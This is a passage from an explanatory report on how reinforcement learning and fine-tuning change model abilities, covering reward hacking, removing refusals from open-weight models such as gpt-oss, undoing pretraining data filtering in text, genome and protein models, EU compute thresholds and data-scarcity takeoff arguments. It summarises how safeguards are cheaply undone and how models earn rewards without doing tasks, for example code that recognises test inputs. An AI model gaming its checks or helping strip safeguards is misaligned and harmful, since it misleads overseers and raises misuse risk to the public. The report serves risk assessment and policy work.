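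An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can never solve.

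Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

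They also found, in a comparison of only two problems, that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. By contrast, a model that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, could not. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

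Other researchers think it does. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. ProRL also used several techniques to keep the long run stable, so training length may not be the only reason its results differ.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in their October 2026 experiments. On mathematics, training usually raised success on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task from a collection of reasoning puzzles, their mathematics-trained Qwen model's success on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gains tended to be largest where the base model rarely succeeded. Whether results improved or worsened also depended on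 the model and the training data. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the change on one programming test, and results for Qwen and Google's Gemma changed in opposite directions on the 2025 AIME.

Cheng and colleagues also examined how the models solved problems. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model, both before and after training, and had a language model sort the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that none of the base model's 16 responses to that question used. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check.

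These methods were not necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts even if training only changes how often it uses methods it already has. For example, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. In a test limited to that many attempts, the improvement would usually look like a new ability.

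The evidence so far supports Yue and colleagues' view that much of the gain comes from making existing methods more reliable. It does not support a general rule that the base model sets the limit, because no experiment can take enough samples to rule out very rare successes. Even if training adds no new ability, a model that needs 100 attempts instead of 10,000 can be useful where its base model was not.

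### Where reinforcement learning stalls

The loop needs a reliable check, and many tasks don't have one. A program can compare a number with the right answer or run a piece of code, but it can't easily tell whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is sound. Another model can act as the judge, but then the training is only as good as its judgement. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off between checking only the final result, which takes little computing power but gives the model little information, and having a model grade each step, which gives more information but takes more computing power. For tasks in the physical world, a single check might require running an experiment.

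Training also stalls when the model almost never succeeds. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, no attempt is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 10% success rate, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one success, but at 0.1%, only 1.6% do. More attempts help, but a model with a one-in-a-million success rate needs about a million attempts to find one success.

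Developers can get around this by first teaching the model to succeed some of the time. Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning before they began reinforcement learning. Developers can also start with easier problems and make them harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training can take a model beyond its base model's reasoning ability. The model also learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, so Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of its attempts.

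A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. A mathematics checker that reads only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution, and training then makes the faulty reasoning behind the guess more likely. When Yue and colleagues checked six hard AIME problems that a trained model had occasionally answered correctly, they found sound reasoning for only four. In programming, a model could pass a fixed set of tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

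More training makes this problem worse, because it reinforces whatever earns the reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the wrong answer "4" to the wind problem, the model learned to give it consistently. Its training record looked like a success, but its MATH500 score was 6 points lower than after training with no reward.

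## What fine-tuning experiments show about dangerous capabilities

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful tasks, or better at them. Very little data is enough to weaken a model's refusals, and people have already done this to thousands of openly available models (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But a willing model's abilities still limit the harm it can do, and those abilities have been harder to raise in some fields than in others.

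Fine-tuning can raise a test score either by improving a model's ability or by making it stop refusing. A model that refuses every question scores zero whatever it knows, so its score can jump even if fine-tuning taught it nothing. To measure a gain in ability, researchers have to start from a version of the model that already answers the questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and fine-tune them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

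Researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks from each field with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods and gave it a web browser.

In biology, the fine-tuned model did much better than the released one on several tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. The browser helps an attacker by letting the model look things up, but it doesn't add knowledge to the model's weights. At finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model still did worse than human experts, even though the team had built extra training data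 for that skill.

The team also compared the model with o3, a stronger closed model. On OpenAI's own biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a browser. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

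Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but its lead may be overstated because the others did not get the same fine-tuning. When the released gpt-oss had no browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models.

Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on harder puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every exercise without hints. Removing refusals brought no gain because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser gave useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time, misusing tools or giving up too soon. The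 model had already been trained extensively on long tasks, which may be why a few hundred more puzzles changed so little.

These results are a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had better methods than most attackers, but they acknowledge that their datasets were small and incomplete and their software tools simple. They did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests measured harmless skills as proxies for dangerous ones. The team also tracked scores by training step and did not vary the number of examples, so the study cannot show whether each doubling of the data would bring the same gain.

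The comparison is also dated. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that leading open-weight models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. Leading open models are now stronger than gpt-oss, and the 2025 result does not show how capable fine-tuning could make them.

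### Keeping knowledge out of the base model

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. The halving had no visible effect. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. This is not surprising, because halving a dataset undoes only one doubling, which often raises scores by just a few points.

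O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much stronger effect from filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the total in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The looser filter used a second program to keep harmless documents in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%.

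The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a relatively harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they measured the probability the models assigned to each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, while their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

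The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, counting both passes through the documents. They gave the same fine-tuning to unfiltered models that had been further trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. In earlier studies, defences added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much.

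Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models none of the knowledge they lacked. This matches the difference between elicitation and teaching. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, so a little training of almost any kind can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts from text that states them.

Resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is still modest in absolute terms, because that is only 0.055% of the number used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and estimates that the computing for such a run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning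 could almost certainly run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. The fine-tuning text came from a public research collection of 24,453 documents, part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Text with truly dangerous content might take more expertise to assemble. But they say that the relationship between the effort put into such a dataset and the effect of training on it is poorly understood. The project's cost is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker would have to pay.

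Filtering also does little when the information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about a passage on a subject missing from their training data. Adding circuit breaking lowered their performance, but no defence withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. A model could still help by explaining or combining what it finds, which these questions did not test.

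The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model could answer half the WMDP-Bio questions. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, or learn it from fewer documents. The team also tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

Casper and colleagues suggest that differences in how the data was filtered may explain why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but not in gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filtering to be sure. They conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science and poorly on tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It is therefore much more useful for limiting what a model can do than for controlling what it is willing to do.

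### Relearning medicine

Later studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss medical sentences in documents about other subjects, so they also tried removing individual medical tokens.

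The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size, so filtering was more effective in larger models.

Fine-tuning on medical text closed the gap with far less training than the factor of 7,000 might suggest. That factor describes pretraining on general web text, where medicine is a small part of the mixture. Fine-tuning text can be entirely medical, so a model learns the subject from it much faster. Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. To match the unfiltered model at the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as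 the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow relearning by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. They removed medical documents from the main training text, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of these documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

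| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression multiplied the text needed by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model.

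The advantage also depended on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models until they had used 0.08% as much text as in pretraining. At that point, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but no worse than the token-filtered ones.

After document filtering, the largest model in the table needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning data, about as much text as a novel, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood hundreds of millions. The results are not directly comparable, because the first study measured loss on medical papers and *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to factual questions. A model can lower its loss a great deal by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning the facts needed to answer such questions.

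### Models of genomes and proteins

Some AI models are trained on genomes or proteins instead of text. They can help scientists design drugs, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, did not train it on the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could teach the model what it had missed.

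The model quickly learned to predict close relatives of the viruses in the fine-tuning data. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on species from one genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining data. Holding back a whole genus made the task much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing genus by only about 20%, and in another family, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

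The model therefore generalised across small differences but not large ones. Restoring its knowledge would require data on reasonably close relatives, but not every missing genome. Wei and colleagues also found that the filtered model's internal representations already contained some information about the effects of mutations, so some of the later gain may have come from existing knowledge.

Their experiment had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison for proteins, pretraining models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger.

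Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. All the models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. Computing for the largest model cost at most about $80. Larger models learned faster per step, but they had more to recover, so their recovery cost more.

In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, by contrast, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Part of the difference may come from how the experiments were designed, since Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. So it is unclear whether filtering would be harder or easier to undo in much larger models.

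The $80 excludes the cost of finding data, which is small here because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Arguments that rely on examples being scarce therefore apply poorly to protein models. The experiments measured how well models predict proteins, and nobody has established how those scores translate into the ability to cause harm.

### Safety margins for later fine-tuning

If people can improve a model after its release, the developer needs a margin between the ability it measures and the level it considers dangerous. The developer can find out how large that margin must be by fine-tuning the model before releasing it. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI deliberately strengthened the model and compared that version, rather than the released one, with o3 and with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework.

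The remaining margin has to cover any improvement a later team makes, which can be large. In the competition mathematics experiments, one large dataset made a model worse, while a far smaller one more than tripled its score. A margin of a few points based on the first result would have been far too small. A model like gpt-oss, which has already had extensive reinforcement learning, probably has less ability left to elicit than one fresh from pretraining, but new data or tools could still improve its performance.

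Developers of closed models have also acted before their tests proved that a model was dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues give three examples from 2025. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. Google explicitly allowed for further training in its report on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, warning that revisions over the next few months could bring the model to a critical level.

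The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests after each round of fine-tuning and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model, and gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month. An open model's safety margin therefore has to last for as long as people use it, even as training methods improve.

Comparing a new model only with those already available can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass the comparison even as capabilities reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

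### The EU rule on modified models

The European Union uses computing power to decide when fine-tuning creates new legal duties. Its AI Act places obligations on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company responsible for supplying it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses much less computing power than that.

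Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the thresholds that apply when a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it: a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification, but takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models if the original model is one.

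The rule is different for the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by that developer, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The developer's existing duties therefore still apply to the fine-tuned version.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute would miss almost every gain in this field that came from a small, good dataset. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the models in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed about 183 billion tokens of fine-tuning to reach the threshold, 600 times as many as the experiment used. The protein models recovered after fine-tuning on at most 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining used.

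The gap is just as wide for reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's mathematics score by training it on 1,000 examples, which took only 26 minutes on 16 processors. Even if each processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous assumption, the total would have been 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the lower substitute threshold.

Crossing the higher threshold, a third of 10²⁵ operations, would cost about $11 million at the price and efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assumed. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with a budget in the millions, would probably stay below it.

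Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. An earlier draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, but the mathematics example used less than a hundredth of even that. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of harmless projects, because compute does not measure what a model learned.

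The broader legal test behind the threshold is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that regulators are to judge this case by case, and that using more than a third of the original compute generally creates a presumption of such a change. On that reading, fine-tuning on a small dataset might still count if it made a model much more dangerous. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the compute threshold, which suggests that it would not.

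Testing the modified model would measure the change directly. A response to the Commission's consultation, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, calls capability tests the best measure but accepts that a compute threshold could give companies legal certainty in the near term. Tests cost more than counting operations, and their results depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities. They would also cover only submitted models, and someone fine-tuning a downloaded model for a harmful purpose has no reason to submit it.

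## Whether the cost of data rules out a rapid rise in danger

Safety margins would matter little if nobody could gather enough data to make a model dangerous. Some people think this is the case. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each doubling of the fine-tuning data brings no more than the same gain as the one before.
2. Good examples of dangerous tasks are scarce.
3. The level at which a model becomes dangerous is far above what base models can do now.

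If all three are true, anyone trying to close the gap will run out of examples, money or time, so fine-tuning cannot make a model dangerous quickly.

The strongest version of the argument allows for a few hundred examples bringing out abilities a model already has, and applies to the harder gains beyond that. An attacker can't openly hire experts to write examples of a dangerous task, and may have no safe way to check whether the examples are right.

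An Effective Altruism Forum post argues that exponential data needs count against a rapid takeoff (a fast rise to far greater AI capability). The author also argues that AI systems could not make up the data shortfall themselves, because new knowledge has to come from slow real-world tests and a simulation is only as good as the assumptions people put into it. The author still expects AI to become very useful and perhaps smarter than people, but slowly enough for people to adapt.

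In the post's main calculation, going from a tenth of all books and internet text to all of it is only 3.3 doublings, which would add 10 points to a score at 3 points per doubling. This assumes that the method of learning stays the same. One reader objected that people learn from far less text than language models do, so a better method must be possible. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. If so, a person resembles a pretrained model, and the comparison is weak evidence about learning from scratch. It also suggests that a learner may need little data after good pretraining, which would apply to anyone fine-tuning a strong base model.

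### A threshold and two base models

Suppose a test of some dangerous skill is scored from 0 to 100, and experts consider a model dangerous at 70. A base model scores 40 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and each doubling of the data adds 3 points. Gaining the 30 points needed to reach 70 takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the data, which is about a million examples.

Then a developer releases a new base model that scores 58 after the same 1,000 examples. Gaining the remaining 12 points takes four doublings of the data, to 16,000 examples. That is six fewer doublings than the earlier base model needed.

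A model that scores S and gains b points per doubling of its training data needs 2^((T − S)/b) times its current data to reach a threshold T. The table shows how this multiple changes with S, b and T.

| Starting score | Threshold | 2 points per doubling | 3 points per doubling | 6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,024 | 102 | 10 |
| 58 | 70 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
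| 67 | 70 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |

Because the gap and the slope are in the exponent, small errors in either make a large difference to the estimate. If the experts can only place the threshold between 65 and 75, the first model might need anywhere from 320 to 3,250 times the data. The slope is just as uncertain. On school mathematics, Yuan and colleagues measured average gains of 1.8 to 7.8 points per doubling, depending on the model.

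They also found that stronger base models gained less per doubling, which would weaken the effect of a new release. If the new model gained only 1.5 points per doubling, it would need 256 times the data instead of 16 times. At 1.2 points per doubling, it would need as much data as the old model.

A need for exponentially more data slows someone down only if good examples are slow to produce. A team of experts writing 1,000 examples a month would need about 85 years to reach a million, but only 15 months to reach 16,000. A program that generates and checks 100,000 examples a day would reach a million in ten days.

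### An early question about fine-tuning and data

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, asked whether fine-tuning might need far less data than the scaling laws of the time implied. In Ajeya Cotra's framework for forecasting AI progress, a model with ten times as many parameters needed about ten times as much training data. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the size of the human brain, would need about 10¹³ training examples.

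But researchers had just reported that a pretrained model could do well at completely different tasks, including some that didn't involve text, after training changed only 0.1% of its parameters. Kokotajlo asked whether this was like training a model a thousandth of the size, which would need only a thousandth of the data.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the answer was mostly yes, though perhaps not with those exact numbers. He thought this mattered little for forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, because somebody would still have to pretrain the full model. He also suspected that much smaller models trained from scratch would do about as well as the adapted ones.

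Another participant pointed out that changing only a few weights doesn't much reduce the computation in each training step, since the computer still has to run the whole model. Kokotajlo replied that the reduction would come from taking fewer steps. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, so training the same model on a thousandth of the data takes a thousandth of the computing power.

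Later experiments suggest that the number of trained weights poorly predicts how much data is needed. When Zhang and colleagues trained up to 32 times as many LoRA weights, the results hardly changed. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a transfer law in which a larger base model needs less task data, whereas a larger model needs more in Cotra's framework.

Shah's point about pretraining applies more to forecasting than to misuse, because the cost of pretraining can delay the first model with a given ability but not someone who downloads that model afterwards.

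### Improvements that need little data

The premise that each doubling of the data brings an equal gain covers only improvements from adding data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many other ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, programs that coordinate several copies of a model, methods of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

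To compare improvements on different tests, they calculated each one's compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement.

One technique, for example, trains a separate model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Having people check each step of the solutions in its training data, not just the final answers, raised the score by about 8 points. Using about 200 times as much pretraining compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

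This calculation assumes a logarithmic curve and shows why such a curve is only partly reassuring. The more data or compute each extra point requires, the more can be saved by a technique that raises the score but needs little of either. In the invented example, a better prompt that added 9 points would cut the data needed to reach the threshold to an eighth.

The table gives some of the team's estimates.

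| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained judge | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on harder mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |
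| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The school mathematics result comes from Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K experiments. With the trained judge, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same 7,500 problems.

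Most of the improvements raised performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other teams' papers, which may have used tests that favored the techniques. Some of the comparisons involved unrelated models or a large model with too little training. A high figure can also mean that extra pretraining barely helps on a particular test. One of their estimation methods implausibly equated training on cleaned papers and choosing the model's most common answer with a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute.

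Most of the gains were also narrow. A model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and little else, while extra pretraining tends to help across many tasks. The team suspected that combining several improvements would yield a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check.

Even so, the estimates show that more data is only one of several ways to raise a score. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised developers to test for danger with the best improvements available, and to treat the results as a lower bound. They cited a 2023 policy under which Anthropic would count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and would act once the model passed half the tasks. In the invented example, such a policy would set the threshold below 70 to leave room for later gains.

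### Whether examples of dangerous tasks stay scarce

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argued that fine-tuning would become available to more and more people, partly because its cost was falling. LoRA had cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, and combining it with less precise storage of the weights cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Models could also write training examples, though researchers disagreed about how well this worked.

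People could also share the cost. In one experiment, training on scattered computers took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a data centre, although the network between them was 100 times slower. Or people could fine-tune separate models and combine them. Researchers have merged a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, and the merged model could do the task in that language.

Merging expert models could weaken the argument that training data for dangerous projects is scarce, because examples of a project's parts may be common even if examples of the complete project are rare. Chan and colleagues made a similar point about abilities for which no combined data exists, but they described merging expert models into one broadly capable model as highly speculative.

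They also considered who would benefit from cheaper fine-tuning. It lowers an attacker's costs, but it also helps governments and other defenders detect or block attacks. They concluded that more attacks would become worthwhile overall, but said they were very unsure which side gains more in fields such as cybersecurity. Their main example was a chemical attack by a small group, and they thought the models of 2023 were too weak to help much with one. They also listed benefits, such as safety research by people outside large companies and versions of models for minority languages.

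Most of their evidence concerns computing costs, which were already small compared with those of pretraining. It is therefore weaker evidence about whether an attacker could find good examples.

There is recent evidence that training data is scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning tasks for AI developers, told the AI news publication Transformer that a shortage of experts severely limits the work (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. He warned that working too fast produces "slop". At Mechanize, another company in this business, one engineer spends about a week on each task. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take about 20 engineer-years, and a million would take about 20,000. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* likewise argues that each further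 task is becoming more expensive to solve.

But anyone with access to a stronger model can often get examples from it. Transformer notes that smaller companies can in effect multiply their computing power several times by training on these examples. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this illicitly with its models. In mathematics and programming, a model can write many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check.

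The scarcity of training data depends on the field. Most protein sequences are public, and computers can check attempts at many programming and hacking tasks. Hands-on laboratory skill is harder to turn into training examples, because much of it isn't written down and checking an attempt may require an experiment.

### How close the base model is

It is hard to judge how far a base model is from a dangerous level of capability, because a model can score no better than guessing until shortly before it becomes good at a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a way to predict some of these jumps. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise show it, so an evaluator can fine-tune today's models to estimate when stronger ones will show the ability without fine-tuning.

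Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using copies saved at many points in pretraining. Their four tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. The copies with 3 billion parameters scored close to chance without fine-tuning, while later copies with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better.

The team fine-tuned the smallest models on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the pretraining loss at which the score began to rise, and fitted this formula to the results:

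E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. More examples raise E, so weaker models can do the task. The team then set D to the handful of examples a user would put in a prompt to predict E for models with no fine-tuning, and checked the prediction against the larger models.

On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. To see how early the method could work, the team then left out the most trained copies. On general knowledge, the earliest successful prediction used models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times less on school mathematics, 2.3 times less on grammar and 1.9 times less on common sense.

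The method was also tested on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them without fine-tuning. The method predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the prediction.

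A low score from an untuned model is therefore weak evidence that danger is far away. If the model improves after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the next model may need no fine-tuning. Scores that stay at chance even with plenty of good data are stronger evidence, but the method has only been shown to predict results about four times ahead in compute. The team also warned that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

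*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halves about every six months. This is a compromise between two other estimates. The first, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is a halving time of about eight months (95% interval 5 to 14), but it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The second is based on the cost of running a model of a given quality, which had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but that drop partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

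If efficiency doubles every six months, that alone is equivalent to having four times the compute after a year. Developers also spend more on each generation of models, so a warning that comes at a quarter of the compute an ability requires may arrive less than a year before the ability does.

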